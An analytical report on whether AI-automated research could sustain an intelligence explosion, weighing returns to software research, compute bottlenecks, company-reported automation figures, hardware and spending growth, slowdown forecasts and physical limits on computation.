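Most of the adjustments are larger than the gap between the final estimate and 1, and they involve a lot of judgement. The doubling in the second row accounts for returns to capability. Forethought assumes that training a model with twice the effective compute helps research as much as two doublings in the number of copies. If it helped only as much as one doubling, the same series of adjustments would end at about 0.6. Someone who thinks more capable models bring little extra research could therefore accept all the other steps and still expect progress to slow down.

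Forethought then simulates a laboratory that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. This provides 900 times as much intellectual work, but the median assumption is that software progress becomes only eight times as fast. The simulations draw that speed-up from between 2 and 32, and r from between 0.4 and 3.6.

In the simulations, the laboratory has about a 60 per cent chance of fitting at least three years of AI progress, at recent rates, into one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of fitting in ten years of progress. For scale, three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT, and another three separated ChatGPT from OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The simulations hold hardware fixed, so all the gains come from software.

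With r at its median of 1.2, and after allowing for duplicated work and limited compute, each doubling of software takes only about 3 per cent less time than the one before. The feedback therefore contributes little, and most of the speed comes from the initial eightfold jump. Forethought also assumes that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits. If those limits are a factor of 10^11 away, the middle of the assumed range, r drops below 1 after roughly two tenfold gains in efficiency. Progress then slows but can remain much faster than today's for some time.

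The distance to those limits is among the least certain inputs. Forethought compares the 10^28 operations it assumes for training the first AI that can automate AI research with about 10^24 for a human lifetime of learning. It then adds guesses about how much improvement over the brain could come from better data and a better learning method. The resulting estimates range from a 10^6-fold to a 10^16-fold improvement. Forethought says readers should not trust the exact numbers, and earlier AI systems may use up many of the easy improvements.

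### Experiments need compute

AI researchers also have to test their ideas. On fixed hardware, the number of researchers can keep doubling while the compute available for experiments stays the same. Whether this limit stops the acceleration depends on how well more thought can replace experiments.

Economists describe such trade-offs with the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function:

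F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Here F is effective research effort, K is compute for experiments and L is the work of researchers, human or AI. The weight γ is between 0 and 1, and ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough researchers can make up for any shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the amount of compute limits F, however many researchers there are.

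The table shows the research effort when compute stays at 1 and both inputs have equal weight.

| Researchers' work | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 100 | 2,550 |

The ceiling on the speed-up can still be high. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a ρ of −0.2, which makes σ about 0.83. At that value, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold.

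Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from how AI companies responded as compute became cheaper relative to salaries. They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The companies used far more compute per employee in response, which gave a σ of 2.58. On this estimate, compute and labor are strong substitutes, and an explosion requires only r above 1.

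But as the best models grow, so does the compute needed for a realistic experiment. When Whitfill and Wu replaced raw compute with the number of experiments close to the size of the largest training runs, they estimated σ at −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make experiments and researchers perfect complements. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because it would mean human researchers could produce an explosion without help from AI.

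Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which seriously weakens the estimate based on that number. The other estimate uses raw compute. If that were the right measure, allowing for the size of training runs should not have changed the result, but it changed it completely.

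There is also a general argument that compute and researchers are not strong complements. Their ratio has changed by orders of magnitude, so if they were hard to substitute for each other, one of them should already have become a severe bottleneck. This argument is weaker if progress depends on the number of near-frontier experiments, which may have changed much less.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that companies could get better evidence by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

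### More copies or better researchers

The rule that r must exceed 1 treats enough copies of a weak AI as equal to one strong AI. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI objects that this is like claiming that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

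Tadepalli therefore divides AI research into many tasks, some of which only people can do at first. For progress to keep accelerating on fixed hardware, AI has to become more efficient at the tasks it can already do and take over the remaining ones fast enough. With efficiency gains alone, the tasks left to people eventually limit the pace of progress. If AI only learns new tasks, the same total supply of AI labour has to cover more and more work.

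Each condition requires its own version of r to be above 1. Tadepalli estimates 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 2.52, and 3.45 for capability, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. The capability estimate depends on METR's time horizons. He calculates from the lengths of 96 METR tasks that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the research work that still requires people. This assumes that METR's tasks are similar in length to real AI research tasks, and that a task's length determines whether AI can do it.

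Both conditions held in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's random simulations. He says the inputs are too uncertain to treat this figure as the probability of an explosion. He also finds that learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the result, more than learning all the other inputs together.

His efficiency figure comes from the shortcut that gave too high a result for Stockfish. He divides the logarithm of yearly growth in efficiency (about 2.5-fold) by the logarithm of yearly growth in staff (about 2.4-fold). The calculation also leaves out growth in compute for experiments. If that compute made up half of research input and grew 3.3-fold a year, as the world's stock of AI chips reportedly has, the figure would fall to about 0.9. The estimate is too close to 1 to tell whether AI research is above or below the threshold.

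### Whether the loop already sustains itself

All these estimates concern a future in which AI does most or all of the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists ask how strong the feedback loop is now. They look for self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress would keep speeding up without growth in staff or hardware.

In their basic model, more research effort makes algorithms more efficient, more efficient algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. The economists measure each effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. If the three elasticities multiply to more than 1, the loop sustains itself.

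They assume that research and efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, which gives an elasticity of 1 for the effect of research on efficiency. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. They estimate that doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points, and assume that doubling efficiency does the same. Since every doubling adds the same number of points, capability on this index grows with the logarithm of training compute and of efficiency.

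The researchers have almost no direct evidence on how much capability adds to research effort, so they calculate how much it would have to add for each doubling of efficiency to provide the effort needed for the next. The threshold is about 15 per cent more research effort per point of capability, a rate at which a gain of 4.5 points doubles research effort.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, AI had no clearly established benefit for engineers' productivity. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. At that rate, a doubling of efficiency would raise research effort by just under half, which is not enough for the loop to sustain itself.

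The economists expect the true figure to be lower, because people tend to overestimate such gains. Technical workers in a METR survey reported a gain of only 1.4-fold to twofold, which would be 2 to 4 per cent per point. Engineering is also only part of research, so even a true fourfold gain for engineers would raise total research effort less than fourfold.

The threshold of 15 per cent is also uncertain. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess for all stages of training, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, and a gain of 9 per cent would exceed it. But the LLaMA models gained only about 10 points from each tenfold increase in compute, compared with the 15 implied by the economists' figure, and using the LLaMA result raises the threshold to about 23 per cent. It is reasonable to conclude that today's loop is too weak, but the opposite is also possible given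 these numbers.

The 9 per cent is also an average over more than a year, and the economists think the effect has been growing. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a note for METR, two of them call the calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

An acceleration could also be real but brief. For example, if AI can improve only one of two processes that each use half of the training compute, Amdahl's law limits the overall gain in efficiency to less than twofold. AI may be especially good at problems where a computer can quickly check the answer, but some of these leave little room for improvement, such as speeding up code that already uses much of a chip's capacity.

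The same limitation could mean rapid progress in programming and mathematics but much less effect elsewhere. More capable AI could bring in revenue to pay for more chips and data. This would strengthen the feedback loop, but it takes longer than rewriting software.

### What AI companies report

In 2026, AI companies began to publish more about how they use AI in their own research. All the figures in this table are self-reported.

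| Company | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Productivity gain in a staff survey | About fourfold |
| Anthropic | Lines of code merged per engineer per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | About eightfold |
| Anthropic | How often the AI's research decisions beat people's | 50% for 2025 models, 64% for Mythos Preview |
| OpenAI | Share of research compute that runs AI for internal coding | Up 100-fold in six months |

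None of these figures measures how much faster research is going. More code can mean more experiments, or just longer programs and more mistakes to fix. OpenAI's increase is a change in spending. Because a share can't exceed 100 per cent, it must have been at most 1 per cent six months earlier. The increase is good evidence that OpenAI's staff find the tools useful, but not of what the company got in return.

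Anthropic has also tried to measure how far AI has taken over its research. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Anthropic's staff sorted their work on models into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the time people spend on it, and used the company's own models to rate how far AI has automated it. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude led 26 per cent of this work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Outsiders can't check the ratings because the company has published only the totals.

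Even if the 26 per cent is accurate, doing that part of the work instantly would make research only about 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. The gain could be larger if AI also helps with the tasks people still lead, or smaller if people have to check its work.

A fourfold gain in research productivity should eventually make models improve faster. Models have gained an average of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, with no sign of such a large speed-up. This is only weak evidence against a smaller speed-up, because improvements may be getting harder to find at the same time, and research done with the newest tools takes months to reach a finished model.

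## What logarithmic returns imply for dates

If AI research can't yet sustain its own acceleration, the date of a milestone depends largely on how fast hardware keeps growing. Under the formula E = a + b log₂(H), each doubling of hardware adds b to E, so the yearly gain is b times the number of doublings in a year. Hardware that grows fivefold a year doubles 2.32 times a year. If growth slows to 40 per cent a year, hardware doubles only 0.49 times a year, and the yearly gain falls by a factor of 4.8. A milestone that was one year away is then nearly five years away.

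A one-off increase in hardware matters much less. At the faster pace, a laboratory that suddenly doubled its hardware would reach its next milestones only about five months sooner.

Better methods also contribute, and their progress may or may not slow down with hardware. The leading score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. If each tenfold increase in training compute adds about 10 points, as it did for the LLaMA models, fivefold growth in compute each year accounts for about 7 of the 14. If compute grew only 1.4-fold a year, it would add 1.5 points. The index would then rise by 8.5 points a year if methods kept improving at the old rate, but by only 3 if their progress slowed as much as hardware's. At today's pace, a gain of 16 points, the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, takes about 14 months. It would take almost two years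 if only hardware slowed, and five and a half years if progress in methods slowed as well.

### Cheaper chips and larger budgets

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in early November, the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of four- to sixfold. The cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 AI chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year. The product of these two rates is 5.2, close to the measured growth in compute. Measured in doublings, about three-quarters of that growth came from larger budgets and the rest from cheaper hardware.

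| Quantity | Growth per year | Doublings per year | Years for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading models | 5-fold | 2.32 | 4.3 |
| Largest data centre | 3.3-fold | 1.71 | 5.8 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5-fold | 1.32 | 7.6 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49-fold | 0.58 | 17 |

The last row is roughly the pace that would remain if budgets stopped growing. Chips have improved at a similar rate for a long time. Epoch AI calculates that NVIDIA's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but is about 200 times as powerful, so it is about 37 times as cost-effective.

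Budgets can't grow 3.5-fold a year for long. At that rate, a training run that cost $1 billion this year would cost $1.8 trillion in six years. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI expects capital spending on AI chips and data centres to approach a yearly rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1 per cent of world output. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70 per cent a year. If all AI spending grew at that rate and the world economy grew at 3 per cent, AI spending would reach 10 per cent of world output in about four and a half years and all of it in just over nine.

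Funding may tighten well before that. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep expanding.

The leading AI laboratories can increase their compute faster than the industry as a whole for a few more years, because they use only part of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of it at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's had been growing about threefold. If two companies started with 20 per cent of the total and these growth rates continued, they would have about 40 per cent after two and a half years and 80 per cent after five. Once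 they had no more share to gain, continued fourfold growth would require the whole industry to more than double its spending every year. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

Progress would continue even if spending stopped growing. Suppose spending went flat after a year in which the world's stock of AI compute had tripled. Two-thirds of the stock would be less than a year old, so spending the same amount again, on chips that provided 1.49 times as much compute per dollar, would double the stock. If no chips wore out, the stock would grow about 1.7-fold the next year and 1.6-fold the year after, and its growth would slow gradually towards 1.49-fold a year.

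### Chips, power and construction time

Manufacturers need time to turn money into working computers. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a gap between generations of chips. Yet Epoch AI also reports that the computing power shipped by Broadcom, which makes AI chips with Google, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. But the high-bandwidth memory these chips need has become more expensive.

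The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing power equal to about 1.5 million H100 chips. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest known data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, it would equal about 6 million H100s by January 2028. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have the equivalent of 3.7 million then, so growth will have fallen below that rate unless a larger site opens first.

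Electricity use is growing quickly as well. AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to the electricity use of the state of New York. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The company expects more than 10 gigawatts in 2027. If it reaches 12, its capacity will have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2025, compared with threefold a year over the previous two years.

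Larger projects also take longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how long they take at each level of investment.

| Step | Typical investment | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
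| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

On average, each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between planning a model and releasing it. Investors who want to see returns before they commit to the next increase therefore have to wait longer each time. Epoch AI calculated that this would delay the first trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035.

The estimate assumes that investors wait. xAI built the first Colossus in 122 days, although a project of that size usually takes up to two years, and companies can apply for permits before they have the money. So far, spending has not slowed as predicted. Epoch AI started from 2.2-fold annual growth in OpenAI's compute spending, but OpenAI's president has since testified that this spending would triple in 2026, to $50 billion. That is only one company and one year, and the longest delays apply to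 projects larger than any yet built.

Longer training runs are another source of growth that will soon run out. Epoch AI finds that leading developers have lengthened their runs about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because better chips and methods arrive in the meantime. Developers will probably reach that length around 2027. If nothing replaced this source of growth, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold.

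### Effective compute and its obstacles

Genewein and colleagues add better algorithms to the calculation. They estimate that each year hardware improves 1.5-fold, investment grows 2.5-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these multiply effective compute by 11.25 a year, which they round down to ten. Without growth in investment, hardware and algorithms would still give 4.5-fold annual growth, or more than 60 per cent of the doublings. Progress would slow noticeably, but by much less than a factor of 4.8.

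Their list of possible obstacles gives several reasons why progress might slow more than this, and these affect different parts of the formula. Shortages of money, chips, energy or suitable sites, or a deliberate slowdown by governments or companies, would reduce the number of doublings per year. If research gets harder as the field matures, algorithms improve more slowly, and so does the constant a. A shortage of good data can make each doubling worth less, which lowers b. What Genewein and colleagues call the evaluation problem can also lower b, because people may be unable to judge superhuman work quickly enough to train a model on it.

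For each obstacle, they also name something that could offset it. For example, income from AI services could pay for more chips, and more capable AI could design better experiments. They consider the size of every effect an open question, so their report doesn't support a particular date, but it shows why a forecaster can't treat the growth of hardware as the only thing that might change.

### Forecasts with a slowdown

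In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), Vladimir Nesov calculated that the computing power of the largest training systems might grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, or 3.55-fold a year. Keeping up that pace would require a $140 billion system in 2028, which he thought barely plausible, and a $770 billion system in 2030, which he thought would not happen unless AI had become a transformative commercial success. If budgets stopped growing in 2028 and chips improved 1.4-fold a year, the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050. If the effectiveness of software grows with the logarithm of hardware, both increases would bring the same amount of progress, but the second would take about 22 years instead of 6.

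In the discussion of *Slowdown After 2028*, a commenter replied that chip production would keep expanding and that total growth would be nearer 1.55-fold a year. Nesov accepted this rate as reasonable, and it moves the date to 2045. Epoch AI's newer figure of 1.49-fold a year for chip performance per dollar would give 2047. Another commenter argued that chip sales pay for chip improvements, so flat spending could slow those improvements too. The date is sensitive to small differences in growth, but the second 2,000-fold increase takes at least 17 years in each of these calculations.

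These dates are for hardware, but Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, forecast what AI models will be able to do. In their model, an AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, depends on effective training compute. Improving algorithms takes experiments, which also need compute, so when compute grows more slowly, algorithms also improve more slowly. They conclude that if the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the time horizon also halves. This is the logarithmic claim with task length measured in doublings, except that it counts better algorithms as part of the return to hardware.

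Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 are families of models whose members differ mainly in training compute. Across both families, time horizons grew roughly as a power law in compute over about four orders of magnitude, with an exponent of 0.454, so a tenfold increase in compute made the tasks a model could manage about 2.8 times as long. The trend flattened somewhat for the largest models, but less so after adjusting for how well each model's size matched its amount of training text.

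OpenAI projects that growth in its compute spending will slow after about 2028. When the model uses those projections, the date at which AI can do one-month tasks half the time moves from 2029 to 2033. For success 80 per cent of the time, the same milestone comes seven years later than on the old trend. If the flattening in the data is real, the delays are longer, and a one-week horizon arrives seven years late instead of two.

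| Forecast | Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and colleagues | One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years |
| Whitfill and colleagues | One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |
| Epoch AI | Trillion-dollar cluster | 5 years |
| Nesov | Second 2,000-fold increase in compute | About 16 years |

A slowdown delays only the milestones due after it begins, and it delays more distant ones longer because more of the remaining progress happens at the slower pace. If progress slows by a factor of 4.8, a milestone originally due one year into the slowdown arrives 3.8 years late, and one due three years in arrives more than 11 years late.

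The one-month forecast is fragile. Whitfill and colleagues assumed that horizons had grown at a steady rate from 2019 to 2025, doubling every seven months. But horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year without a matching jump in the growth of training compute, so horizon growth was not simply proportional to compute growth. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of roughly five hours in late 2025. A working month is about 167 hours, so at tenfold a year models would reach a one-month horizon around the middle of 2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins. The recent pace may not last, but the forecast is more useful for showing how delays accumulate than for its predicted date of 2033.

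Toby Ord expects a slowdown more because of returns than because of supply. In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, he predicts "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". Developers could still increase reinforcement learning about tenfold before it used as much compute as training on text, and perhaps tenfold again after that. They could also let models reason for longer. Once developers have used up these increases, he expects further scaling to matter perhaps half as much as before. He allows that a new way to use compute could replace the old ones, as reasoning did when larger training runs became too expensive.

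### Reasons the slowdown might not come

A participant in the same thread quoted OpenAI's reply to such arguments, which is that better models bring in more customers, whose payments fund more compute and hence better models. Value would then grow along with cost, as in Altman's argument. This holds as long as revenue keeps up with cost, as it did for the leading companies in 2026. It can justify rapid growth for several years, but the companies' revenue can't exceed the size of today's economy unless AI also makes the economy grow much faster.

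In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's researchers expected limits on compute to slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, but thought that more investment in algorithms would partly offset the slowdown. They also thought it likely that AI would substantially automate AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, which would bring a one-month horizon sooner. The newest models are close to that range or already in it, but the evidence on how much they speed up research is still poor.

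The forecast by Whitfill and colleagues can't settle this, because they assume that experiments, not researchers, limit progress. When they added human researchers as an input, halving the growth of compute cut the growth of horizons by about 45 per cent instead of 50. They did not model a sudden, very large supply of AI researchers. If such researchers could make up for a shortage of compute, algorithmic progress could speed up just as hardware progress slowed down.

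*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* also shows how much the assumed rate matters. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, and with a doubling every 218 days, the horizon would reach one month about 4.8 years after o1's release. If the starting horizon is off by a factor of two, that date changes by only 218 days, whereas halving the doubling time makes it 2.4 years earlier and doubling it makes it 4.8 years later.

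A slowdown in hardware growth would probably take time to affect progress. A commenter on Nesov's post expected that if compute growth fell sharply by 2029, progress would not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032, because developers would still be learning to use the machines they had. Forecasters who look for a slowdown in test scores could therefore miss a hardware slowdown that had already begun.

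### Physical limits

Physics could limit hardware even if the economy keeps growing. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. An H100 chip uses up to 700 watts to do about 10^15 operations a second, or 7 × 10^−13 joules per operation, which is about 250 million times the minimum for one bit. If an operation on 16-bit numbers had to erase only 16 bits, chips could become about 15 million times as efficient, which is 24 doublings. Ordinary circuits erase many more bits than that, which leaves less room for improvement.

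Landauer's limit applies only to computers that erase information. Resch notes in *Limiting factor to the Intelligence Singularity?* (2023) that a reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run every step backwards, would in principle need no energy to calculate. Nobody has built a practical one, and a real machine would still have to erase its errors.

Another physicist, Seth Lloyd, calculated a limit in 2000 that no design can avoid. Under quantum mechanics, a system can change from one distinguishable state to another at most 4E/h times a second, where E here is the system's energy and h is Planck's constant. One kilogram of matter contains about 9 × 10^16 joules if all its mass counts as energy, so it can perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations a second. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so the limit is higher by a factor of 5 × 10^35, or about 119 doublings.

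No engineer could get near this limit with familiar materials, because Lloyd's computer would have to turn all its mass into energy and run at hundreds of millions of degrees. It would also run short of memory first. Lloyd estimates that a kilogram of matter in one litre can store about 2 × 10^31 bits, which is 65 doublings above an H100's 80 gigabytes. If the scarcest resource determines effectiveness, only about 65 steps remain for a task that uses all the available memory and computation. Resch adds that a larger volume would provide more memory but slow down any calculation whose steps have to happen in order, because signals would travel further.

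### What a finite number of steps would exclude

If the logarithm holds, hardware can add at most 119b to the effectiveness of software on a one-kilogram machine. A machine with the mass of the Earth would add only another 82b, even at Lloyd's limit. Effectiveness therefore can't rise infinitely as long as b stays fixed.

Growth at today's rates must end too. At 2.32 doublings a year, 119 doublings would last 51 years. At the rate chips are getting cheaper, they would last about two centuries. Money, factories and electricity will limit growth long before Lloyd's number does, so his number is no use for predicting progress in the next few decades.

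But 119 doublings of hardware could still raise ability a great deal. If ability kept rising with compute as it did for the LLaMA models, they would add about 13 times the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. A line fitted to twelve models is not reliable when extended that far, but a finite number of doublings is no evidence that machines must stop near human ability.

The steps could also come quickly. If the first took one year, the loop with doubly exponential hardware would complete all 119 in about 5.4 years. Factories could hardly keep up with that pace, but the limit would then be their speed, not the number of doublings. A finite supply of steps therefore doesn't exclude a technological singularity.

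AI could change the world a great deal even if the best models became no more capable. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the cost of running a fixed AI workload falls fourfold a year, a job that takes $1 billion of computing today will cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Millions of people could then afford work that only a few companies can pay for now.
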